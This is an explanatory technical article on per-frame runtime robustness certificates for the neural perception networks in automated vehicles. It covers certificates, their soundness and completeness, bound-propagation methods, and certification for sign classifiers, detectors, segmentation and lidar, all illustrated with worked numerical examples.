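# Per-frame robustness checks at runtime as assurance for automated-vehicle perception

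## What a per-frame robustness check does

Automated vehicles use neural networks to turn camera images and lidar sweeps into information about the road, such as the type of a sign or the position of a pedestrian. Many of these networks are known to give a different output after certain changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice. Testing on recorded drives is a poor way to find such changes. They seldom arise by chance, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a test gives no guarantee about changes it did not include. A per-frame robustness check is a second program that runs beside the network while the vehicle drives and computes, for each input, whether a small change could have produced a different output.

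A network that classifies traffic signs receives one frame, meaning one camera image or one lidar sweep, and outputs, for example, "speed limit 50". The check then tries to prove that no slight change to that frame's pixel values, whether from sensor noise or an attacker, would have made the same network output "speed limit 80". If it finds a proof, the vehicle can use the output. Otherwise, the check flags the frame, and the vehicle has to rely on something else. The proof shows only that the output is stable, so a network that mistakes a 50 for an 80 still passes if slight changes to the pixels wouldn't alter its answer.

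### Distance, boundary and certificate

The frame x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) is the network's answer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions with one answer each, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes. Any classifier with more than one answer has a boundary, and some inputs lie right beside it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) write in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere", and for that reason the usual approach is to check individual outputs.

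Most papers measure distance in one of two ways. The first is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). At a distance of 0.005, every value may change by up to 0.005, a little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The second is Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change in a few pixels or a tiny one in very many. The two scales differ, so a distance means little unless its norm is given. For example, changing all 3,072 values by 0.005 gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.28.

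The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of the frame that the check covers, most often every input within some distance ε of x. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write the check as a function with two values:

C(x) = 1 if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and C(x) = 0 otherwise.

A certificate is a proof that the answer is the same throughout S(x) or, for methods that rely on random sampling, a statistical guarantee of this at a stated confidence. The robustness radius of x is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the largest distance x can move in any direction without changing the answer. Asking for a certificate at a given ε is therefore the same as asking whether the radius is at least ε. A program that answers only yes or no can also find the radius by binary search. Liu,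 Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, started with the interval from 0 to 0.256 and stopped at a width of 0.001, which takes about nine calls per input.

### A radius one can work out by hand

A linear classifier has an exact formula for its radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive it as the first step towards an algorithm for deep networks. Suppose there are only two kinds of sign, and the score for each is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The margin, the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up, is then a weighted sum as well, w·x + b, and the boundary is the flat surface on which it equals zero. Changing the frame by δ changes the margin by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is never larger than the length of w times the length of δ,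 and it reaches that size only when δ lies along w. The shortest way to the boundary therefore runs along the weight vector, and

radius = margin / length of w.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with w = (3, −4), b = −0.6 and x = (0.8, 0.2). The margin is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0 and the length of w is 5, so the Euclidean radius is 1.0/5 = 0.2. Moving x by 0.2 in the worst direction gives (0.68, 0.36), where the margin is zero. If distance is instead measured by the largest change to any pixel, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, and the radius is about 0.14.

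A large margin is not evidence of a large radius unless one also knows the weights, because doubling w and b doubles every margin and leaves the boundary where it was. The number of pixels matters too. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and a frame has a margin of 3, the Euclidean radius is 0.54, but the radius measured by the largest pixel change is just under 0.01, or two and a half brightness levels. The second radius is so small because thousands of tiny changes, each of which reduces the margin, can together change the classifier's answer.

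With more than two classes, the check computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and takes the smallest. Each distance is the lead over that rival divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, so the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula no longer gives the radius directly. DeepFool replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation, steps to it, and repeats until the answer changes. The distance from x to the final point is an upper limit on the radius, because an input with a different answer exists at that distance. A certificate must give a lower limit, a distance within which no such input exists, and it does this by bounding how much the network's scores can change. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because a better attack may succeed.

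### When the proof does not come

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard terms "sound" and "complete" to describe checkers. A sound checker never certifies an input whose answer can change within the perturbation set, and a complete checker certifies every input that is robust. Soundness is essential for a safety check, and it must hold for the running code as well as the theorem. Tobler and colleagues found bugs in a published certifier that made it approve outputs that were not robust.

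Completeness is desirable but requires a lot of computation. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, complete checking is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds for one yes-or-no question on a network of 100 neurons. Programs fast enough to run in a vehicle are therefore usually sound but incomplete. When one of them returns 0, a harmful change may exist within the perturbation set, or the program's bounds may have been too loose to rule one out, in which case the frame's true radius can still be large.

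The looseness of the bounds in practice is known only for very small networks, where exact radii are available for comparison. On their 100-neuron digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete method gave radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, excluding those computed as zero. At 44%, a frame with a true radius of 0.02 gets a computed radius below 0.009, so a check set at 0.01 flags it even though it could withstand twice the required change. For a seven-layer convolutional network, several days of computation did not produce the exact radii.

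Larger networks make the problem worse. Lorenz and colleagues trained two traffic-sign classifiers on images altered by attacks, a standard way of making networks harder to fool. At a maximum pixel change of 0.01, their certifier succeeded on 40.1% of test images for the network with two convolutional layers and 0.0% for the one with six. They attribute the drop to the certifier's poor scaling, which is plausible, but without exact radii it is impossible to tell how many of the uncertified images were also fragile. An engineer who finds every frame flagged would not know how many were fragile either.

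### A figure for the test set, a decision for the frame

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two uses of the same certifier by when it runs. Offline certification runs before deployment, computing C(x) for each image in a test set and averaging the results. Online certification runs during operation, and its result applies to the frame that has just arrived.

In their tests on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of single signs in 43 classes, a classifier with ordinary training was right on 92.1% of the test images, and the certifier succeeded on 46.7% of them for pixel changes of up to 0.005. Another classifier, trained to be easy to certify, was right on 90.0% and certifiable on 83.2%. These offline results help engineers choose between the two networks, and most would give up two points of accuracy for that gain. However, the results do not identify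 which frames on a future drive will be robust, and they hold only for frames that resemble the test set. Weather, a new camera or an attacker can produce frames that do not.

An online certificate needs no such condition, because it is a proof about this network and this frame. But the vehicle needs a fallback for when the proof fails. Mangal and colleagues give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, for "no answer", which replaces the predicted class on every input without a certificate. In the self-driving example that Lorenz and colleagues describe, the driver then takes over, which is a drawback if it happens often. Run online over the same benchmark, the check would flag 53.3% of images with the ordinary classifier and 16.8% with the certifiable one, even with no attacker. Both networks are small and classify signs already cropped from the scene. A driving stack must first find the sign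 in a full camera image, a harder task that these percentages don't measure.

Some offline figures cannot be converted into an online rate because they depend on knowing the correct answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the share of certified images rose from 4.8% to 60.0% on the same benchmark, against an attacker who may place one square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image. An image counts as certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of two masks laid over it. A vehicle on the road has no correct label to compare with, so the 60.0% measures the network's quality, not the share of frames that a runtime check would let through.

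### The frame received and the scene behind it

Any disturbance happens before the check runs, so the received frame may differ from the undisturbed frame that a clean lens and an unaltered scene would have produced. The check can still cover the undisturbed frame if the perturbation set is symmetric. In that case, if the received frame lies within ε of the undisturbed one, the undisturbed one also lies within ε of the received one. A certificate for the received frame covers everything within ε of it, so the network would have given the same answer to both frames. Mangal and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and it is why a check on possibly corrupted input is worth running.

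Not every perturbation set has this symmetry. Suppose the set contains only brightened versions of a frame, to represent glare. The undisturbed frame is then darker than the received one, so it lies outside the set around the received frame. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) sets out the remedy, which is to check the inverse set, made up of all the frames that the disturbance could have turned into the received one. For glare, these are the darker versions of the received frame.

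Symmetry determines what a certificate covers, but it does not ensure that a disturbed frame will get one. A disturbance of size ε can move a frame up to ε closer to the boundary. If the undisturbed frame has a radius of 1.5ε, the received frame may have a radius of only 0.5ε, and the check will then flag it even though the answer never changed. Only an undisturbed radius of at least 2ε ensures that the received frame is still robust at ε, and even then an incomplete checker might fail to prove it.

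The argument also depends on the disturbance staying within ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and that altered inputs can have certificates too. A sticker that changes the pixels by far more than ε can push a frame so far into the region of a wrong answer that the check passes it. Lorenz and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe an online certificate as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input.

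### Certified and wrong

A wrong answer can pass the check even without an attacker. Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input. All of its answers are certified, though most are wrong. Brau and colleagues point out more generally that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Proving an answer correct would require having the true answer at the moment of prediction, and a vehicle that had it would not need the network.

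The effect also appears in realistic classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday objects in 1,000 classes. At a Euclidean radius of 0.14, 70.06% of images received a certificate (the certified ratio), but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. Almost 14% of images were therefore missed errors, meaning wrong answers that passed the check, and these made up about a fifth of everything it passed. ImageNet is much harder than reading signs, so the proportion should be lower for a good sign classifier, particularly as wrong answers tend to have smaller radii.

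The usual figures, accuracy and the certified ratio, do not show how many errors pass the check. The certifiable sign classifier of Lorenz and colleagues was wrong on 10.0% of images and had certificates for 83.2%. Given those two numbers, anywhere from none to all of the errors could have passed the check. Anyone judging such a system also needs the number of images that were both certified and wrong.

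## Choosing the perturbation and the output to protect

Before anyone can compute C(x), an engineer has to decide which altered frames belong to S(x) and what counts as the same answer. For a sign classifier the second choice is simple, because the network gives one class per frame. Other networks in a driving stack return a list of boxes, a label for every pixel or a steering angle. For these, the property has to compare the network's output on an altered frame with its output on the received frame. Much of the published work instead compares the output on the altered frame with the correct answer from a labelled test set, so a builder has to rewrite those properties before using them on the road.

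### Properties for different outputs

For a sign's class, the property is again f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). This can be stricter than the vehicle needs. If the network outputs "speed limit 50" when the undisturbed frame would have given 80, the vehicle mostly loses time, but the reverse error is dangerous. A builder worried only about speeding could require that no frame in S(x) gives a lower limit than the received frame does. The check can then ignore classes with higher limits, so more frames pass.

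A steering angle is a continuous number, and almost any change to the frame moves it a little. The property therefore needs a tolerance δ:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in S(x).

The tolerance has to come from the vehicle. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) derives its tolerance from the room a car has on either side of its lane.

Object detectors are harder. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a small change to the frame can remove a box, create a false one or alter a label. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, use the terms vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling for attacks that cause these errors. For one detected object with class c and box b, the following property rules out vanishing and mislabelling:

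for every x′ in S(x), the detector returns a box b′ with class c, a score of at least τ, and IoU(b, b′) ≥ t.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's box that is 40 pixels wide and 100 high shifts sideways by 10 pixels, the shared area is 3,000 pixels and the total is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At the common threshold of 0.5, the box could shift by a third of its width and still pass. A vehicle that has to drive close to the pedestrian may need a tighter limit on the nearer edge. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a property of this kind for a reduced detector whose input is only 52 by 52 pixels.

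A property attached to a detected box cannot protect an object that the detector missed, such as a pedestrian erased from its output by a disturbance. The builder needs another property for the space the vehicle is about to enter, requiring that no frame in S(x) produce a box there with a score of at least τ unless the received frame produced one too. When the perturbation set is symmetric and contains the undisturbed frame, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one frame in S(x), so the property fails and the check flags the region.

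Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, proved the box condition for a small network that locates a runway in aerial images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their program computes an interval for each of the box's four coordinates that holds throughout S(x), then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those intervals. For changes of up to 0.0004 per value, about a tenth of a grey level, it certified that 97.2% of the boxes kept an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. At 0.0008 the share fell to 27.8%. When they instead applied ordinary interval arithmetic to the IoU formula, with the same coordinate intervals, they could certify only 25.0% at 0.0004.

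This network always returns exactly one box, so a detection cannot disappear. A driving detector produces many candidate boxes and discards those that overlap a better one, a step called non-maximum suppression. Cohen and colleagues leave this step for future work. Lébé and colleagues say that non-maximum suppression, IoU matching and the prediction of box coordinates make guarantees for detectors difficult to obtain. Their detector is more resistant to attacks but has no certificate.

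Robustness is also harder to guarantee when one network feeds another. Cohen and colleagues compare their runway detector with another team's network, which finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. The detector kept every box for changes of up to 0.0002, but the corner network tolerated only 0.00000001, so a guarantee for the pair can cover changes no larger than the smaller figure. Even that assumes the crop stays the same when the box moves. A stack that crops a sign from the camera image before classifying it has the same structure.

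### Verdicts for objects and pixels

Suppose a frame contains 20 objects and the check has a 95% chance of certifying each one, independently of the others. The chance of certifying all 20 is 36%, so a single verdict for the whole frame would flag nearly two frames in three, often because of one object, such as a distant parked car. With a verdict for each object, the vehicle can keep using the other 19 detections and treat only the doubtful one with caution.

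In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) produced such verdicts for existing detectors by randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the frame. For each box, they computed how far every edge could move, and they marked the box with a red cross if a perturbation within a Euclidean distance of 0.36 could make it disappear or change class. If a dog is detected in only some of the noisy copies, it shifts the position of every later box in the list, and the boxes no longer line up from one copy to the next. To keep the verdicts separate, Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes into bins, either by class or by position in a three-by-three grid, so that the dog doesn't affect the certificates for cars in other bins.

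The case for separate verdicts is even stronger in semantic segmentation, where the network gives each pixel a class such as road, car or person. The property for pixel i is that fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) for every x′ in S(x). Images in Cityscapes, a standard street-scene dataset, have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so a joint verdict fails if any one of 2.1 million labels can change. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, tried joint verdicts on synthetic data with 100 components, one of them five times as error-prone as the rest. The method that treated all 100 as one answer failed almost as soon as the components made any errors.

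Fischer and colleagues let the network abstain on single pixels. A pixel keeps its label only if the network assigns it the same class in a large enough share of the noisy copies. Otherwise it gets "no answer". They also limited the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image to 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of error per pixel could produce some 2,100 false certificates in an image.

On 100 Cityscapes images, at a Euclidean radius of 0.17, their network labelled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 11%. An ordinary network labelled 97% correctly. The certified result took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for a plain prediction. The network tended to abstain where two classes meet. A thin band of unlabelled pixels around a nearby car is probably harmless, but a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide is nearly all edge and could go entirely unlabelled.

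Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, removed most of that cost. They built a segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a change of length d in the frame changes the network's scores by at most L × d in total. The margin between two scores can change by at most √2 times that amount, so every pixel has a certified radius of

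margin at that pixel / (√2 × L).

One forward pass supplies all the margins, and the formula doesn't use the correct labels, so it works on the road.

The same bound can be applied to any group of pixels, such as those labelled "person" in the vehicle's path. An attacker has one budget, ε, for the whole frame and must divide it among the pixels. Several labels can change at once only if the sum of their squared radii is at most ε². Suppose ε is 0.1 and four pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. Each label could change on its own. The two smallest squared radii add up to 0.0085, but adding the third brings the sum to 0.0149, which is over the limit of 0.01, so at most two of the four labels can change together. A builder can require, for example, that at least 90% of a pedestrian's pixels keep their label, and can check this with a sorted list of the radii.

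| Method on Cityscapes (1,024 by 1,024 pixels) | Certified correct at radius 0.1 | Certified correct at radius 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 81.80% | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| Smoothing, more noisy copies | 83.13% | 84.84% | 62–63 s |
| Smoothing, fewer noisy copies | 53.48% | 38.91% | about 60 s |

The percentages count only correctly labelled pixels. The share of pixels whose label cannot change, whether or not it is correct, is at least as high, so at runtime the Lipschitz check would flag at most 18.2% of pixels on average at a radius of 0.1. Smoothing certified more when it ran for a minute per image, but that is too slow for a moving vehicle. Massena and colleagues measured the 0.1 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. They used a convolutional network because standard attention layers, common in newer vision models, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

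An average over the whole frame can also hide poor results on the objects that matter, because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene. Massena and colleagues tested their method on polyps in endoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. That figure includes pixels the network misses without any attack, and a result for polyps may not carry over to pedestrians. Still, a builder should ask for the certified share of pixels in each class.

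### What a radius of 0.14 means in grey levels

Zargarbashi and colleagues certified their ImageNet classifier at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such a network, has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.14 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by 0.14/√150,528, or 0.00036, which is about 0.09 of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a change of the same length, an attacker could instead move 1,274 values, under 1% of them, by one full level each, or a single value by 35 levels.

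Sensor noise easily exceeds this distance. If every pixel value varies randomly with a standard deviation of one grey level, the total change has a length of about 1.5, eleven times the radius of 0.14. Nearly every frame from such a camera is therefore too far from its noise-free version for the certificate to cover it.

That does not mean the noise will change the answer. For a linear classifier, a change of length r aimed straight at the boundary reduces the margin by r times the length of w. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value typically moves the margin by only σ times the length of w, because most of the contributions cancel. If the noise is one grey level, a frame with a radius of 0.14 is therefore about 36 standard deviations from the boundary. This figure does not apply exactly to deep networks, but it helps explain how a deep network can work well with a noisy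 camera and still fail after a tiny aimed change.

If a builder is concerned only with measured sensor noise, a limit on the probability of a changed answer is more suitable than a radius. A radius also has to be converted to grey levels again for each image size. The radius of 0.1 that Massena and colleagues used, on images of more than three million values, amounts to an average change of 0.014 of a grey level per value.

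### Fog, brightness and camera angle

Weather and lighting change frames by far more than any of these radii. Brightening all 150,528 values by a tenth of the full scale produces a change of length 39, nearly 280 times 0.14. A certificate for a ball large enough to contain a night-time image would cover that image, so Ghalan and colleagues go too far in concluding that a bound over such a ball is uninformative about real disturbances. They reason that the ball also contains images that no camera could form. The practical problem is that a ball this large would almost certainly contain images with other answers, and the check would flag every frame.

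The alternative is a perturbation set with a single parameter. For fog it can be written as

x(s) = x + s × (x_fog − x), with s between 0 and 1,

where x_fog is the same scene in dense fog. All the values change together as s grows, so the set is a line through the space of images. Brightness works in a similar way, and the runway network shows how much easier such sets are to certify. Cohen and colleagues certified 66.7% of its boxes for brightness shifts of up to 0.008, compared with 27.8% for independent changes a tenth as large.

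Obtaining x_fog is difficult at runtime. A simulator can render a scene twice from the same position, as Ghalan and colleagues did, but a vehicle has only the frame it received. It would have to compute the foggy version from a formula, which requires the distance to everything in view. If the received frame is already foggy, the check must also recover the clear scene. A certificate therefore depends on the formula as well as the network. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard fog formula whose images looked fairly realistic, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog.

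Changes of camera angle are better suited to runtime use, at least for signs. A sign is flat, so geometry determines how it will look after a small camera rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to a metre on networks from the verification competition. For one network trained on small photographs of everyday objects, the method certified 69% of cases when the camera rolled and 7% when it turned sideways. It certified no cases for the traffic-sign networks under any of the six changes. However, 178 of the attempts ran out of time, so the zeros partly reflect unfinished proofs, although the paper takes them as evidence that the networks lack robustness.

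A certificate for a one-parameter family, such as brightness changes, gives no protection against a few altered pixels. A passing cloud changes the image by more than a small distance ball allows, so a certificate for the ball does not cover it. A builder worried about both kinds of change needs two checks, or one check over a perturbation set that includes both.

### Moved, added and deleted lidar points

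A lidar sweep is a variable-length list of points, each with three coordinates. Points can move because of measurement error, go missing when a surface returns too little light, or appear where rain or an attacker's laser sends back a false signal. Distance describes only movement, because a missing point has no position to compare. For moved points, S(x) contains every sweep in which either the movement of each point or the total movement (the square root of the summed squared distances) is at most ε. For added and deleted points, it contains every sweep that differs by at most k points, wherever those points are.

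A detector can be strong against one kind of change and weak against another. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacked detectors on two large driving datasets. Models that group the points into vertical columns resisted moved points well, but the coarse grouping made them vulnerable to added ones. Deleting points harmed detection most on the dataset recorded with a sparser, 32-beam lidar. As *Hi-ALPS* (2025) points out, a failure under attack may reflect an unusually strong attack instead of a weak detector. Still, these results suggest that checking robustness only to moved points would miss important weaknesses.

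Certificates for a limited number of altered points rely on voting. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random samples of the point cloud and takes the majority answer. If 10 of 1,024 points are altered and each sample has 16 points, about 85% of the samples contain no altered points, so their votes cannot change. The majority answer is safe if its lead is too large for the remaining samples to overturn, however far the altered points have moved. *PointCert* (2023) gives the same kind of guarantee without the statistical uncertainty.

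*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) also uses a vote to protect against moved points, taken among 32 overlapping groups of 128 points. The groups are formed from the structure of the whole shape, so that small movements should seldom shift a point from one group to another. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes with 1,024 points each, the paper reports certificates up to a total movement (L2 norm) of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. Spread evenly, 0.12 is less than 0.004 per point. For a car about 4.5 metres long, scaled to a radius of 1 as is common with such data, that is roughly 8 millimetres.

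This certificate may be unsound, because the formula for its radius limits how many points can change groups but doesn't account for how the classifier responds when points move within their group. A builder would need this gap closed before relying on the method. The comparison with smoothing is also less clear than it looks. Fischer and colleagues had already used smoothing to certify against point movement in 2021, on a task that labelled each point of a drawn object with the part it belonged to. On objects with 2,048 points and a total movement of 0.17, their method labelled 62% of points correctly and abstained on 32%, taking 54 seconds per object.

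Proofs that don't rely on sampling or voting have handled much smaller point clouds. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports certificates for 74% of test objects when each coordinate could change by up to 0.005, but the objects had only 16 points each, and each proof took about 11 seconds. None of these certificates covers detection in a driving sweep, which has tens of thousands of points and many objects that the detector must find before it can classify them.

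## Computing the bound for one frame

Once a builder has stated the property, the check has to prove it for every frame in S(x). It cannot try them one by one, because even if each of 3,072 pixel values could take only two levels, the number of altered frames would have 925 digits. Programs instead pass the whole set through the network in a simplified form. The simplification determines how much computation the check needs and how many robust frames it flags needlessly.

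A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to compare most of the methods by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

score of class A = h1 + h2, score of class B = 2h1 + 0.05

margin = h2 − h1 − 0.05

The received frame is (0.6, 0.4), so h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.5 and A leads by a margin of 0.25. Each input may change by up to 0.1. The answer is robust if the margin stays above zero for all changes within that range.

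### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the forward pass with a range. Here x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x1 − x2 therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h1. Similarly, h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.15, so the check flags the frame.

The frame is in fact robust. h1 reaches 0.4 only when x1 is 0.7, and h2 falls to 0.3 only when x1 is 0.5. These cannot happen together, but the interval bound treats the two neurons as independent even though they share an input. For a general ε, the interval bound on the margin is 0.25 − 4ε, which proves a radius of 0.0625, half the exact radius of 0.125.

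Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r,

where |W| is the same table of weights without their minus signs. For ReLU, the program simply applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes. Its weakness is the missing signs. Contributions that would cancel in the real network add up in the half-width, and this happens again at every layer.

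Computing a separate range for each class score makes the bound looser than necessary. A is then at least 0.3 and B at most 0.85, so the margin could be as low as −0.55. An easy fix is to subtract the two formulas before inserting the ranges, which gives the −0.15 above. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last layer with the margin calculation.

Intervals also do better when the perturbation set has a single parameter, such as a brightness shift. If the shift adds the same amount s to both inputs, the first layer computes (0.6 + s) − (0.4 + s), which is 0.2 for any s. A program that writes the shift into the first layer therefore gets exactly 0.2 for h1, so for shifts of up to 0.1 the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the frame passes. A program that converts the shift into a separate range for each pixel ignores the fact that both pixels shift by the same amount, and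 its bound is −0.15 again.

On networks with ordinary training, interval bounds are usually too loose to certify anything useful. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the bound in the training objective, starting with ε at zero and raising it slowly, so that the network learned weights that keep the bound tight. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, this reduced the share of images without a correct, proven answer from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to eight grey levels. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where about 6% of images had a correct, proven answer for changes of up to one grey level. That was the first such result on ImageNet, but the share is too low to be useful in a vehicle.

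### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation expresses each neuron as a formula in the inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel. In the example, neither sum inside a ReLU ever falls below zero, so the ReLUs change nothing and

margin = (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) − 0.05 = 2x2 − 0.55.

The margin no longer depends on x1. Its minimum is 0.05, at x2 = 0.3, so the check certifies the frame that interval bounds had flagged.

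This works exactly only if the program knows the sign of every sum. When each input may move by 0.12, x1 − x2 runs from −0.04 to 0.44. The ReLU then returns zero for some frames in S(x) and x1 − x2 for others, and no single linear formula covers both. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose such a neuron between two straight lines, in a method they call CROWN. If y is the sum inside the ReLU, and it lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are

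upper line: u/(u − l) × (y − l)

lower line: a × y, with a anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above it. For the lower line, CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least −l and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the line and the graph.

In the example, a larger h1 reduces the margin, so the worst case uses the upper line for h1. Its slope is 0.44/0.48, or about 0.917, and substituting it gives

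margin ≥ 0.083x1 + 1.917x2 − 0.587.

At x1 = 0.48 and x2 = 0.28 the right-hand side is −0.01, so the check flags the frame. The true lowest margin is +0.01, but the gap between the line and the ReLU lowers the bound by 0.02, just enough to make the proof fail. In this network, linear bounds can prove robustness up to ε = 0.117, close to the exact limit of 0.125.

For a deep network, the program works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight in that sum is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. Each line depends on a sum over the layer before, so the result is a new weighted sum one layer closer to the input. The program repeats this until it reaches the input, where it has a linear classifier whose margin is never higher than the network's anywhere in S(x). The formula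 for linear classifiers then gives the lowest value of that margin over S(x), which is its value at x minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or minus ε times the length of the weight vector if distance is Euclidean.

To draw the lines, the program needs l and u for every hidden neuron. It finds them by running the same backward calculation for each layer, which takes up most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues show that for m fully connected layers of n neurons, the computation grows as m²n³, while a forward pass grows as mn². The ratio is mn, so a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons needs roughly as much computation as 7,000 forward passes. The lines also depend on ε, so finding the radius, rather than a yes or no for a single ε, requires repeating the calculation in a binary search.

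On a CIFAR-10 network of that size with ordinary training, CROWN proved an average radius of 0.0017, measured as the largest change to any pixel value. This is less than half a grey level, but 26% more than an earlier method that had to give both lines the same slope. The figure overstates the network's robustness because Zhang and colleagues tested each image against only one randomly chosen rival class. The radius against all nine rivals can't be larger and will often be smaller.

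Later programs improve the bound by adjusting the slopes a for each frame. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid proof, so a program can search for the slopes that give the highest bound and stop whenever it runs out of time. These programs now also handle residual connections, pooling and the attention layers of transformers. A builder must still confirm that the program has valid lines for every type of layer in the network.

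### Exact search

If the linear bounds are too loose, a program can split the problem into cases. At ε = 0.12, only the sign of x1 − x2 is uncertain. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2x2 − 0.55, which is never below 0.01. Where x1 is less than x2, h1 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.55, which is never below 0.21. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the frame is robust even though the linear bounds could not.

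At ε = 0.13, the first case reaches −0.01 at the point (0.6, 0.27). This is a real altered frame for which the network outputs B, so the program can return it as a counterexample. An exact checker that finishes always produces a proof or a counterexample, so any frame it flags really is fragile.

Counterexamples are also useful during development, because attacks can miss them. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after a strong attack with ten restarts of 200 steps each. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a 2.

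The difficulty is that k neurons of uncertain sign can produce 2^k cases, or about a thousand trillion for k = 50. *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact solver, avoids splitting many of the ReLUs into their two cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function during its search. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how the algorithm repairs these violations as it searches, splitting a ReLU only when necessary. The original tests used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. According to Zhang and colleagues, finding the exact radius of one input to such a network could take several hours.

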